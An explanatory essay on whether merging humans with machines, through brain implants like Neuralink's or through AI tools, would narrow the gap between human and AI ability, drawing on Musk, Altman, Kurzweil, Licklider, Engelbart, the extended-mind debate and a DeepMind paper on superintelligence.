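# Would merging humans with machines narrow the gap between biological and digital intelligence?

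## What the claim says and how the gap can be measured

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), merging with machines means connecting human thinking to AI systems so that people keep up as those systems improve. The connection could be a brain implant or constant use of AI software. The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil have made similar arguments. Critics reply that AI gains more from each advance than people do, so the gap grows however closely people connect themselves to it.

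The claim is that the more closely people couple their thinking with AI, the smaller AI's lead over them will be. Biological intelligence here means the abilities of human brains, and digital intelligence means the abilities of AI systems that run on digital computers. Integration is any lasting coupling of a person's thinking with a machine, from an AI assistant to an implant.

### Musk's wording

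The usual quotation comes from a talk that Musk gave at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017. Fortune (2017), citing CNBC, quotes him as saying that over time "we will probably see a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence". He thought the matter was "mostly about bandwidth", meaning the speed of the connection between a brain and its owner's digital self, especially the speed of output from the brain. He said a fast enough interface would help achieve a symbiosis that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". Roughly, the control problem is whether people can keep AI doing what they want, and the usefulness problem is whether people will still have anything to offer.

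In the fuller wording, Musk forecast that the merger would "probably" come and hoped that it would "maybe" solve both problems. Other accounts dropped these qualifiers. ScienceAlert printed the same remarks as a flat prediction that the merger will come and that it solves both problems. The organisers' own account, the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), was more cautious, describing closer merger as only "one potential path forward".

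In an Axios interview, published as *Elon Musk*, Musk said that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin" and that Neuralink's long-term aspiration was symbiosis with AI. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still forecasting that AI may overtake human intelligence, this time within five years. These forecasts are consistent with the view that merging with AI will let people keep up. Musk did not claim that the human brain would catch up by itself, so a chart of AI scores climbing past human scores does not refute him.

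### Degrees of integration

Musk counts ordinary technology as a partial merger. "To some degree we are already a cyborg," he said in Dubai, and ScienceAlert reported that his examples were phones, computers and instant answers from Google. He calls these a digital "tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system (his "animal brain") and the thinking cortex. If that counts, integration covers at least five different arrangements.

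Three of them need no surgery and are already in ordinary use. A person can consult a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, and use or ignore the result. A person can converse with an AI assistant, going back and forth while the work is in progress. Or a person can delegate to an agent, an AI system that carries out a job of many steps and returns the finished product. With each step along this list, the person sees less of how the answer was produced. Vance, in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, treats chat windows and agents as the way everyone else deals with AI.

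The fourth arrangement, reading signals from the brain, requires a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain to a computer by recording brain activity or stimulating the brain. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that governs movement. Software translates the activity there into intended movements and moves a cursor accordingly.

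Merging humans with machines is still mostly experimental. Neuralink had implanted or otherwise enrolled more than 30 participants by 25 November 2026, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration would let it begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The participants will be people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. The trial will test how well they can operate digital devices by thought and whether the implant stays safe and reliable over the long term, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run a trial does not allow a company to sell its device.

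China's medical regulator registered an implant called NEO on 13 March 2026, and a patient at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai received the first commercial one on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026). NEO's electrodes sit above the dura, the membrane that encloses the brain, and the decoded signals drive an air-powered glove that closes the wearer's hand. *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (ECNS, 2026) reports that patients must be between 18 and 60, have a spinal cord injury in the neck that has been stable for at least six months, and be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm. 王 cautions that the technology is not yet in widespread commercial use. Neither NEO nor the Neuralink trial is open to a healthy person who wants to keep up with AI.

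Writing signals into the brain to narrow the gap is further off. Doctors already use electrical stimulation in cochlear implants, which deliver sound to deaf people, and in deep brain stimulators, which steady the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but neither device supplies knowledge or reasoning from an AI system. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports that Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, was awaiting regulatory approval in January 2026 and that Musk expected its resolution to be low at first.

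How close a machine is to the nervous system and how much of the thinking it does are separate matters, so these five arrangements, including the intermediate ones, are not successive steps toward a single mind.

 

An office worker who gives an AI agent an afternoon's analysis hands far more thinking to a machine than Arbaugh does when he moves a cursor with his implant. The implant sends his intentions to a computer, and he receives the computer's output through his eyes and ears, like anyone else. Vance therefore overstates what the implant does in writing that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

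### Four measures

Whether any of this narrows the gap depends on which gap one has in mind. Take a task that yields a score, and let H be the score of the person alone, A the score of the AI alone, and C the score of the two working together. Then:

- Unaided gap = A − H, the AI's lead over a person working alone.
- Team gap = A − C, the AI's lead over a person who works with AI.
- Augmentation = C − H, the improvement that AI brings to the person.
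- Synergy = C − max(H, A), the pair's advantage over whichever of the two does better alone.

The last two come from research on human-AI teams, including *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation the right yardstick where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In other cases, they argue, most people assume that a combined system should outperform both the human and the AI alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two.

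The unaided gap equals the team gap plus augmentation, because A − H = (A − C) + (C − H). Augmentation is the part of the AI's lead over the lone person that working with AI makes up, and the team gap is the part that remains. Once the AI outscores the person, synergy is the team gap with its sign reversed, so a person with AI can match AI alone only if synergy is at least zero.

### A worked example

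In an invented example, an AI system nearly doubles its score on a task in a year, while a person improves by two points.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone (H) | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| AI alone (A) | 50 | 95 | +45 |
| Person with AI (C) | 70 | 93 | +23 |
| Unaided gap (A − H) | −10 | 33 | +43 |
| Team gap (A − C) | −20 | 2 | +22 |
| Augmentation (C − H) | 10 | 31 | +21 |
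| Synergy (C − max(H, A)) | 10 | −2 | −12 |

The table supports both a pessimistic and an optimistic reading, depending on which gap is measured. The AI went from 10 points behind an unaided person to 33 points ahead, so a pessimist can conclude that the gap has widened enormously. In year two, a person working with AI scores within two points of the AI alone, so an optimist can conclude that the gap has nearly closed.

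"Narrow" is ambiguous too. It can compare people with and without AI at the same date, and in year two working with AI cuts the person's deficit from 33 points to 2. It can also compare one date with another. On that comparison, even a person working with AI has lost ground, since the pair led the AI by 20 points in year one and trails it by 2 in year two. The promise that people will keep up with AI is about change over time, but evidence that AI helps people today bears only on the comparison at a single date.

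Augmentation has tripled, so the AI helps the person more than before. But synergy has disappeared, and anyone who cared only about the score would use the AI alone.

Real experiments produce both patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake and, in a separate task, classified images of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with AI 69%, which gives augmentation of 14 points but a team gap of 4 and synergy of −4. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people with AI 90%, which is 17 points above the AI and 9 above people alone. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, but people alone were less accurate than the AI on the reviews and more accurate on the birds.

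These measures have limits. A two-point gap in scores can mean a large difference in errors. If the invented scores are percentages of correct answers, the pair in year two makes 7 errors per hundred and the AI makes 5, so the pair makes 40% more errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that improvement usually gets harder near the top of a scale, and suggest that researchers may want a measure that allows for this. A single accuracy score also leaves out time, cost and the seriousness of mistakes. In radiology, for example, a doctor who adds nothing to average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches a few disastrous errors. A result on one task is also weak evidence about the next, as the reviews and the birds show.

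### Why a team gap near zero is ambiguous

C can come out almost equal to A for very different reasons, so we can't conclude from that result alone that the person has kept pace with the machine.

Suppose the AI of year two answers 100 questions and gets 95 right. One person checks every answer, corrects 3 of the 5 errors, and wrongly overrules the AI on 5 answers that were correct. The pair scores 95 + 3 − 5 = 93. Another person copies the AI's answers without checking them and miscopies two of the correct ones, so that pair also scores 93. The team gap is 2 in both cases, though only the first person exercised judgement. The team gap is the number of correct AI answers that the person spoils minus the number of wrong ones that the person corrects, so a value near zero may mean that both numbers are small or that both are large.

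Augmentation does not settle the question and can mislead. A person who scores 62 alone and 95 by copying the AI perfectly has an augmentation of 33 points, more than the conscientious checker's 31. When the AI is far ahead, a person can easily improve a lot by accepting its answers without checking them.

Researchers call this habit overreliance. People take the AI's suggestions as strong guidelines and do not look for further information. The opposite failing is underreliance, where people ignore good suggestions out of distrust, which lowers the pair's score below the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it, which would explain the hotel reviews.

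The difference matters greatly for Musk's version of the claim. A person who accepts whatever the AI produces may show a team gap of zero, but has solved neither of the problems Musk named in Dubai, usefulness and control. The person is not useful, because the AI would have done as well alone, and someone who never overrules a system hardly controls it.

An experimenter needs more than average scores to tell people who check the AI's answers from people who copy them. One method is to record each person's answer before revealing the AI's, then count how often the person overrules the AI and how often they are right to do so. Another is to plant errors among the AI's answers. A person who checks will catch some of them, so the pair's score will fall by less than the AI's, while a copier's score will fall by the same amount as the AI's.

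## The case that integration narrows the gap

Some proponents of merging argue that people fall behind AI because the connection between a brain and a computer is slow, and that implants with a faster connection would let them share in AI's future abilities. Others argue that merging doesn't require surgery, because people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads. On this view, the fair comparison is between AI and a person who uses AI, and that person improves whenever the AI does.

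### Musk's argument in steps

Musk explained his reasoning in an interview with Altman, who was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Business Insider's *Elon Musk has some really strange ideas about connecting computers* quotes the main passages. Together with his remarks about output in Dubai, they make an argument in six steps:

1. People already have a digital extension of themselves in their phones, computers and applications, and it can do far more than they can do alone.
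2. The link between the brain and this extension is slow, which limits what the two can do together.
3. Output from the brain is slower than input to it, so output is the worse bottleneck.
4. A high-bandwidth interface to the cortex would remove the bottleneck.
5. A person with such an interface would share in AI's gains, becoming what Musk called an "AI-human symbiote".
6. If anyone who wants the interface can have it, nobody need fear an AI dictator, because "we are the AI collectively".

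Most people would agree that phones and computers extend what they can do, and researchers can measure how slow the link between people and these devices is. The claim that a fast link would let people share in AI's gains is harder to support. A faster cable between two computers does not speed up the slower one, so a faster link to an AI system would help only if it carried something that the system or the person lacked.

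A faster link between person and machine would probably help most in conveying what the person wants. Suppose an AI system can draw plans for a house in one minute but needs an hour of questions to learn what the client has in mind. A link that carried this exchange ten times as fast would cut the job from 61 minutes to 7, while doubling the drawing speed would save 30 seconds. This assumes the client knows what she wants and is just slow to say it. If she spends the hour making up her mind, the faster link saves almost nothing.

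Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024, describes an imagined AI system that picks up the connections behind an essay someone has in mind, turns them into instructions, and has a model research and write the piece in seconds. It also points out that much human skill is tacit, meaning people have it without being able to write it down, and that closer fusion might let AI systems use it. If that is right, people will have something to add even when AI is far more capable in general, because an AI can't learn what a particular client wants from general ability alone. The essay concludes that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up, but that "we have no idea" whether it will be enough.

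The sixth and last step is about dictators. Business Insider reports that Musk did not want one company or a small group to control AI, and hoped that wide access to the interface would prevent this. But millions of people with implants could restrain an AI system that works without people only if together they were a match for it. This step therefore assumes that people with implants will keep up with AI, so it can't be evidence that they will.

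In *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Erler and Müller (2025) regard Musk's reasoning as the standard argument in this area, but find it much less clear how exactly the augmentation would happen.

In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto published on 2 October 2026, Saturnin Pugnet argues that AI's capability keeps growing while people's ability to direct, understand and govern it does not, which he calls the "bandwidth problem". He contrasts two remedies, constraining the machine from outside ("alignment-by-control") and coupling human values and intentions to it directly ("alignment-by-integration"), and expects only integration to last. In his account, a brain-computer interface (BCI) widens the link between people and AI, offers the brain as a blueprint for an aligned AI, and supplies training data from which AI can learn what people value without inferring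 it from what they write and make.

The training data would be useful even if no individual ever kept up, since it might make AI systems better disposed towards people who trail far behind them. That would help with the control problem but would not narrow the gap in ability. Pugnet also believes that people can settle the terms of integration only in a brief interval before AI becomes too powerful to steer. Large numbers of healthy people would then have to receive implants within that interval, and companies are still testing them on patients with paralysis.

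### Kurzweil and Altman

Kurzweil's version is more radical than Musk's. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and then accelerate until people and computers essentially merged around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he forecast that people would link the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and reasoning, directly to computers.

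In Kurzweil's forecast, the computer supplies extra cortex. Some of a person's thinking would run on digital hardware, and better hardware would make the person a better thinker, so the comparison with a faster cable no longer applies. His is the only forecast of the three in which the person's own ability would rise along with the machine's. It also requires the most advanced technology, because the device would have to write reasoning into the brain, which no existing implant does. By his own dates, AI would be at or above human level for about 16 years before the merger, so even if he is right, the gap would open before it closed.

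Altman's essay *The Merge* (2017), which shares its title with Vance's profile of Arbaugh, starts from the danger of conflict. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, Altman reasoned, they will fight, and people and AI might both want to be the dominant species. He therefore hoped for a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being, and thought that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humanity might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then die out. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.)

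Altman took a broad view of merging. People could plug electrodes into their brains, he wrote, or they "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". His version is easier to achieve than Musk's but promises less, since someone could be close friends with a system that outperforms her at everything. The essay gives a reason to want people and AI on the same side, but hardly any reason to expect their abilities to converge.

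His evidence that the merge had already begun also poses a problem for the optimistic case. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, and that social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. In these examples, people have become more closely coupled to machines and have lost some control over their own behaviour.

Altman has kept to the theme since. In a June 2025 blog post quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this remark with his 2017 essay and with his predictions that whole classes of jobs would disappear. Fortune reported that by July he was thinking, for the first time in over a decade, about what would follow superintelligent AI. These remarks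 convey his aims and expectations but add no argument to the essay. Musk's five-year forecast, also from July, leaves very little time for implants.

### What Merge Labs proposes to build

Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, a research company that intends to carry out the merge. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published on 15 January, announced that OpenAI was joining the first funding round of the company, whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) notes that Bloomberg put the round at $252 million and TechCrunch's source at $250 million, with Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the other reported investors. Altman co-founded the company in a personal capacity while running OpenAI, so he has an interest on both sides of the deal.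 The other founders are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig.

Merge Labs wants to build a BCI with much higher bandwidth than existing ones by combining biology, devices and AI. According to Gazeta.Ru, the company plans to avoid surgery by using methods such as ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. A device that needs no surgery would suit healthy people far better than one that requires a hole in the skull. *Merge Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the company intends the technology to be safe and accessible for broad use, which Musk's sixth step requires.

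OpenAI's announcement gives no bandwidth target and no date for a product. It says AI would speed up the research, and AI "operating systems" would interpret the user's intentions and work reliably even when the signals from the brain are "limited and noisy". To get reliable commands from poor signals, a system must predict part of the message. That could make the device much more useful, but the user would supply less of the result than the system's speed suggests.

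### Licklider's symbiosis

The tool version is older than any of these companies. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took the word symbiosis from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close dependence on each other. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and is that insect's only source of food.

J. C. R. Licklider described a symbiosis in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for decisions. He distinguished this from tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, where the person still supplies all the initiative and direction. He also distinguished it from systems that engineers tried and failed to automate fully, in which people stay on to do the leftover jobs. Those people "are there more to help than to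 be helped", he wrote, and he suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines".

In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during his working hours to find out how much of it was routine. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He noticed, to his embarrassment, that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they would take.

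If a computer did all of that preparatory work instantly, the same person could do nearly seven times (1 ÷ 0.15) as much thinking in the same hours, without any special connection to the brain. The 85% comes from Licklider's informal record of his own work, a limitation he readily admitted. The argument also depends on the person being needed for the other 15%, since the pair would no longer outperform a computer that could do that work too.

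Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, but he predicted "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He calculated that this left five years to develop human-computer symbiosis and 15 to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

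In the blog post *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) reads Licklider as saying that the period of augmentation may be transient but will last long enough to be worth thinking through. So in the founding text of human-computer symbiosis, Licklider promises some very productive decades, but not that people will keep up indefinitely. People and computers were still working together after 1980.

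### Engelbart's compounding gains

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gives the tool version its best answer to the charge that only machines build on their own progress. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, began from the same fact that troubles Musk, which is that a person affects the world only through "limited motor channels" such as the hands and the voice. He observed that people already solve problems too complex to grasp at once by breaking them into small steps, with the help of artifacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and these aids rather than widen the channels.

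One of his examples was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts when the writer ran a stylus over them. The writer would type less, but someone who can rearrange a draft in moments will also try more arrangements, put down thoughts in any order and sort them later, and in time take on more complicated subjects. An improvement in one basic skill can therefore lead to changes throughout a person's repertoire.

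Engelbart therefore proposed that researchers pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. They would begin with tools for programmers, who could then build better tools. He saw no reason why gains in intellectual effectiveness could not rival the gains in travel since the days of the horse and the sailing boat. He doubted that native intelligence was the limit on a person's effectiveness.

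If he was right, a person with AI also becomes more capable over time. Whether they improve as fast as AI itself is an empirical question that his framework cannot settle, and an AI system that can use the same software tools will also gain from improvements to them.

Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" but denied that it meant any increase in native human intelligence. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the system of person and aids. In terms of the four measures, he promised to raise C, the score of the person with the machine, but not H, the score of the person alone. Advocates who say that *people* will keep up need a further reason to count the system as the person.

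### The extended mind

In the philosophy paper *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that parts of the world outside the skull can literally be parts of a person's mind. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about three-tenths of a second. Good players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit.

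A player might instead have a neural implant that does the rotation as fast as the computer. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers saw no relevant difference between the implant and the button except location, which was the point in dispute. They therefore proposed the parity principle, which holds that something in the world is part of a person's cognitive process when it does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

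Clark and Chalmers extended the argument from processes to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Since the notebook plays the same part in Otto's life as memory does in hers, Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook.

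Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that Inga's brain has a much faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. They answered with a third character, Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. Lucy may think less efficiently, but she still has her beliefs, as long as she can retrieve them without a struggle. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a slow link does not prevent a phone or an AI system from being part of someone's mind, and a fast implant would improve a merger that had already happened. The first step of Musk's argument, that a person's digital extension is already part of the self, relies on something close to their view.

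They did not think that every tool qualifies. Otto's notebook meets four conditions, and the fit with an AI assistant is uneven:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | An AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant | Yes | True of some heavy users |
| The information is directly available, without difficulty | Yes | Usually |
| The person automatically endorses what it supplies | Yes | Only if the person does not check |
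| The person consciously endorsed the information in the past | Yes, Otto wrote it down | No, if the assistant has just composed the answer |

Clark and Chalmers thought the last condition was debatable. They also thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

Clark applied the idea to generative AI in a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He argued that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems from brains and non-biological resources, and that people should judge AI's promises and threats with this in mind. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, are less sure that extended cognition describes generative AI. When a writer accepts an AI's continuation of her sentence, she has not fully intended the words,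 because they came from outside her, but the AI has done more than store or carry out her existing thoughts. The two researchers coined "midtended" for this middle ground between intended creation and extended cognition.

### The coupling objection

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind, hold that being coupled to a tool does not make it part of the mind. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a long proof, but the pencil does no mathematics. It is a fallacy, they argue, to infer that something is part of thinking because it affects thinking. They also say that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people read them in a certain way.

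One can accept the objection and still think tools are important. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival position, embedded cognition, according to which a person's thinking depends heavily on the surroundings but the surroundings are never literally part of the mind. An embedded theorist can share all of Licklider's and Engelbart's hopes and still say that the computer helps a person think without becoming part of that person's mind.

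Clark replies that nobody claims the notebook thinks. A single neuron does not think either, but it belongs to a mind because of the role it plays in a larger system. The same test should apply to the notebook. On this view, the notebook counts as part of a mind because of its role, and coupling only allows it to play that role.

The reply answers the charge that the argument treats something as part of a mind merely because it is connected to it. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that a cognitive process must be biological or have meaning of its own, because they will reject the parity principle. The more an AI system reasons for itself, the less it resembles the inert marks in a notebook, which weakens the objection about meaning. But it also starts to look like a second thinker, so it is not obviously part of the user's mind.

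### Whose ability is it?

Whether integration narrows the gap depends on whether the machine's ability can be credited to the person. Erler and Müller describe a common distinction between true enhancements and mere tools. On this view, a calculator doesn't make its user any better at mathematics, because it does the multiplication for her. They acknowledge that the extended mind thesis challenges this view. Gertler, restating Clark and Chalmers's argument, describes a person who keeps a calculator clipped to her at all times and uses it consistently, so that it may count as part of her own processing.

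If the AI counts as part of the person, as the extended mind thesis holds that it can, her score is C rather than H. The unaided gap then compares the AI with only part of her, so the team gap is the one that matters. Her deficit shrinks, but only because the AI is now counted as part of her. The AI's score and the pair's score haven't changed, so the team gap is no smaller.

People also more readily credit someone with beliefs held outside her head than with abilities held there. Clark and Chalmers allowed that some of a person's beliefs might reside in her secretary or accountant, but few people would call her good at tax law because her accountant is. An AI system that does a whole job from a short instruction is more like the accountant than the notebook.

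The third condition, that the person automatically endorses whatever the tool supplies, raises a further difficulty. This is harmless with the notebook, because Otto is trusting his own earlier judgement. But a person who copies an AI system's answers unchecked would come closest to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions while contributing least. An advocate who wants the AI to be part of the person, and the person to be useful and in control, has to give up automatic endorsement and explain what replaces it.

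Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) attempt such an explanation in *AI as Part of Self*. They want developers to treat AI as a component of the user's own thinking, and they argue that safety must come from how person and machine regulate each other, because constraining the machine from outside will not be enough. This is close to Pugnet's conclusion but does not depend on implants. Their conditions are that people keep responsibility for goals, values and judgement, and that systems have to justify their answers and signal uncertainty. They warn that unstructured delegation leads to deskilling and to "cognitive surrender", in which people hand authority to the machine without reflection. This is a position paper, and its case depends on people keeping those responsibilities in practice.

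People might also extend machines. Clark holds that the living organism remains the core of an extended mind and its most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this by describing systems in which a machine is at the centre and people online extend its processing. Licklider's "humanly extended machines" were of this kind. Engelbart's idea of an executive capability, which covers planning the work, choosing the next step and supervising the whole, offers a way to tell the two cases apart. If a person does these things, the machine extends her. If an agent plans a week's work and stops twice to ask for her signature, the agent has the executive role and she extends it.

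### What each version needs to be true

The implant version depends on facts about brains and devices:

- Slow communication, and not slow thinking, is the main thing that holds back a person who works with AI.
- An interface can raise the rate at which people convey their choices well above what hands and voices allow, and the gain comes from the person and not from software's guesses.
- Healthy people can have the interface safely and at a bearable price, and they can have it while they still have something to add.
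- For Kurzweil's version, a computer can also add to the brain's own reasoning, which requires writing into the cortex as well as reading from it.

The tool version can do without any of these, but it makes heavy demands on the people who use the tools:

- A person with AI does at least as well as the AI alone on the tasks that matter, and goes on doing so as the AI improves.
- People who rely on AI keep enough skill to set its goals and catch its mistakes.
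- Better tools speed up human improvement enough for Engelbart's compounding gains to match the pace of AI. Licklider's more modest version, in which symbiosis is an interim stage, can survive without this last premise, but the claim that people will keep up cannot.

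## The case that the gap keeps widening

People who expect the gap to widen accept that tools make us more capable. But they argue that faster computers help an AI system in more ways than they help the person using it, so the person gains from every advance and still falls further behind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives the fullest recent statement of this view. It considers how AI might develop after it reaches human level. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

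### Six advantages that grow with computing power

An AI system is a program, and its developers have the complete code. Any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run it, and operators can speed it up, pause it, or copy it along with everything in its memory. Nobody can do this with a brain. Genewein and colleagues list six resulting advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which increase as computers improve:

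| Advantage | What it consists of | Why more computing power increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds | Faster machines read and write more per second |
| Internal processing speed | The system reasons faster, or follows more lines of reasoning at once | Faster chips shorten each step, and extra chips run more steps in parallel |
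| Working memory and memorization | The system can keep far more material in use than a person can, and can memorize large parts of the internet | Bigger machines have more memory and quicker access to it |
| Substrate independence | The same system can move to another computer, or run on several at once | Every better computer is a possible upgrade for an existing system |
| Lossless replication | Operators can copy a system with all its experience, and start, pause or restore the copies at will | More hardware runs more copies |
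| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can store, replay and pool what they have learned | More copies gather more experience, and faster links pass it round |

A person who works closely with AI could share in some of these advantages. Memory is the easiest to share, since people already look things up on their phones all day. But looking up a fact is different from having it in mind. A lawyer whose AI system holds ten thousand pages of evidence in working memory can ask it which witnesses contradict each other. She can't hold all those pages in her own mind, so the AI will have to find any connection that shows up only when they are considered together.

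An AI system that reads ten books in a minute and reports on them saves its user weeks of work, though she may still need a quarter of an hour to read the report. If next year's system reads a hundred books in that minute, the report may be better, but she will read it no faster. An implant might speed up her instructions to the system, but it would not speed up her thinking about the reply.

Digital intelligence can be copied, an advantage that is harder for a person merged with a machine to share. She can set a thousand copies of an agent to work, but there is still only one of her. If each copy's work takes five minutes to check, checking it all will take her about 83 hours. She could have other copies check the work and give her a summary, as managers do, but then she would have to trust their checks.

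A person merged with a machine can't become substrate-independent, because she can replace her computer but not her brain. Hardware upgrades improve only the computer, however closely the two are joined.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that more computing power widens the gap between people and AI systems. People would still benefit from faster computers, for example by collecting and automatically processing more data, but "AIs will benefit disproportionately". They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so the gap could widen quickly.

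This judgement is drawn from the list, which doesn't measure how much either side gains. It concerns the unaided gap, AI's lead over a person working alone. An optimist could accept all six advantages and reply that a person with an AI system has them too. But the list shows that such a person would mostly receive their results, while the reading, reasoning and learning happened in the AI system.

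### A moving benchmark

The optimist's reply makes superintelligence hard to define, a problem Genewein and colleagues discuss in a remark on their definitions of AGI and ASI. They define both by comparison with human performance, but people perform better with better technology, education and textbooks, so the human benchmark moves. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then having it do the task, so no system could count as superhuman.

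They solve the problem by tying the human benchmark to a fixed date. An ASI must reliably outperform imaginary groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must also work faster than they do, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

Comparing AI with people who have only the tools of 2010 is a sensible way to measure AI, but it can't tell us whether people integrated with machines will keep up. The definition excludes the extreme case in which people do the task by having an ASI do it, which is close to what advocates of merging hope for. It also leaves open whether the result would count as a human achievement, the question about credit that the extended mind thesis raised.

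They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which does allow people to use the AI. Under this definition, a system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as together with a large group of people.

So human obsolescence is a team gap of zero, with a large group now in the place of the single person. Since people can reach that point just by copying the AI's answers, the pessimist shouldn't predict that people with AI will fall ever further behind it in accuracy. The better prediction is that synergy will shrink until adding people makes no difference. (Speed is another matter, because a system that has to wait for a signature is slower than one that doesn't.)

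Genewein and colleagues think this definition sets a higher bar than their main one, and that it might be much higher if people can use AI to amplify their abilities far into the superintelligent range. This is a considerable concession to advocates of merging, because it means that AI alone could outperform an entire research field and people working with it could still improve the result.

In the end they decide against the definition, partly because it makes it easy to overlook people's continuing role. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking to a powerful ASI, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. That role would last, but it wouldn't require people to keep up with the ASI. Similarly, a cathedral wouldn't be built without the bishop who commissions it, though he may know nothing about vaulting. People's role might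 also shrink if AI systems learned their values from brain recordings, as Pugnet proposes, because the systems would need to ask them less often what they want.

### Copies that learn together

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, considers the sixth advantage, shared experience, decisive. His argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* begins with hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precisely made chips, but exactly the same model can run on different machines. Analog hardware like the brain's uses very little energy, but what it learns depends on the quirks of that particular piece of hardware. Hinton calls such computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

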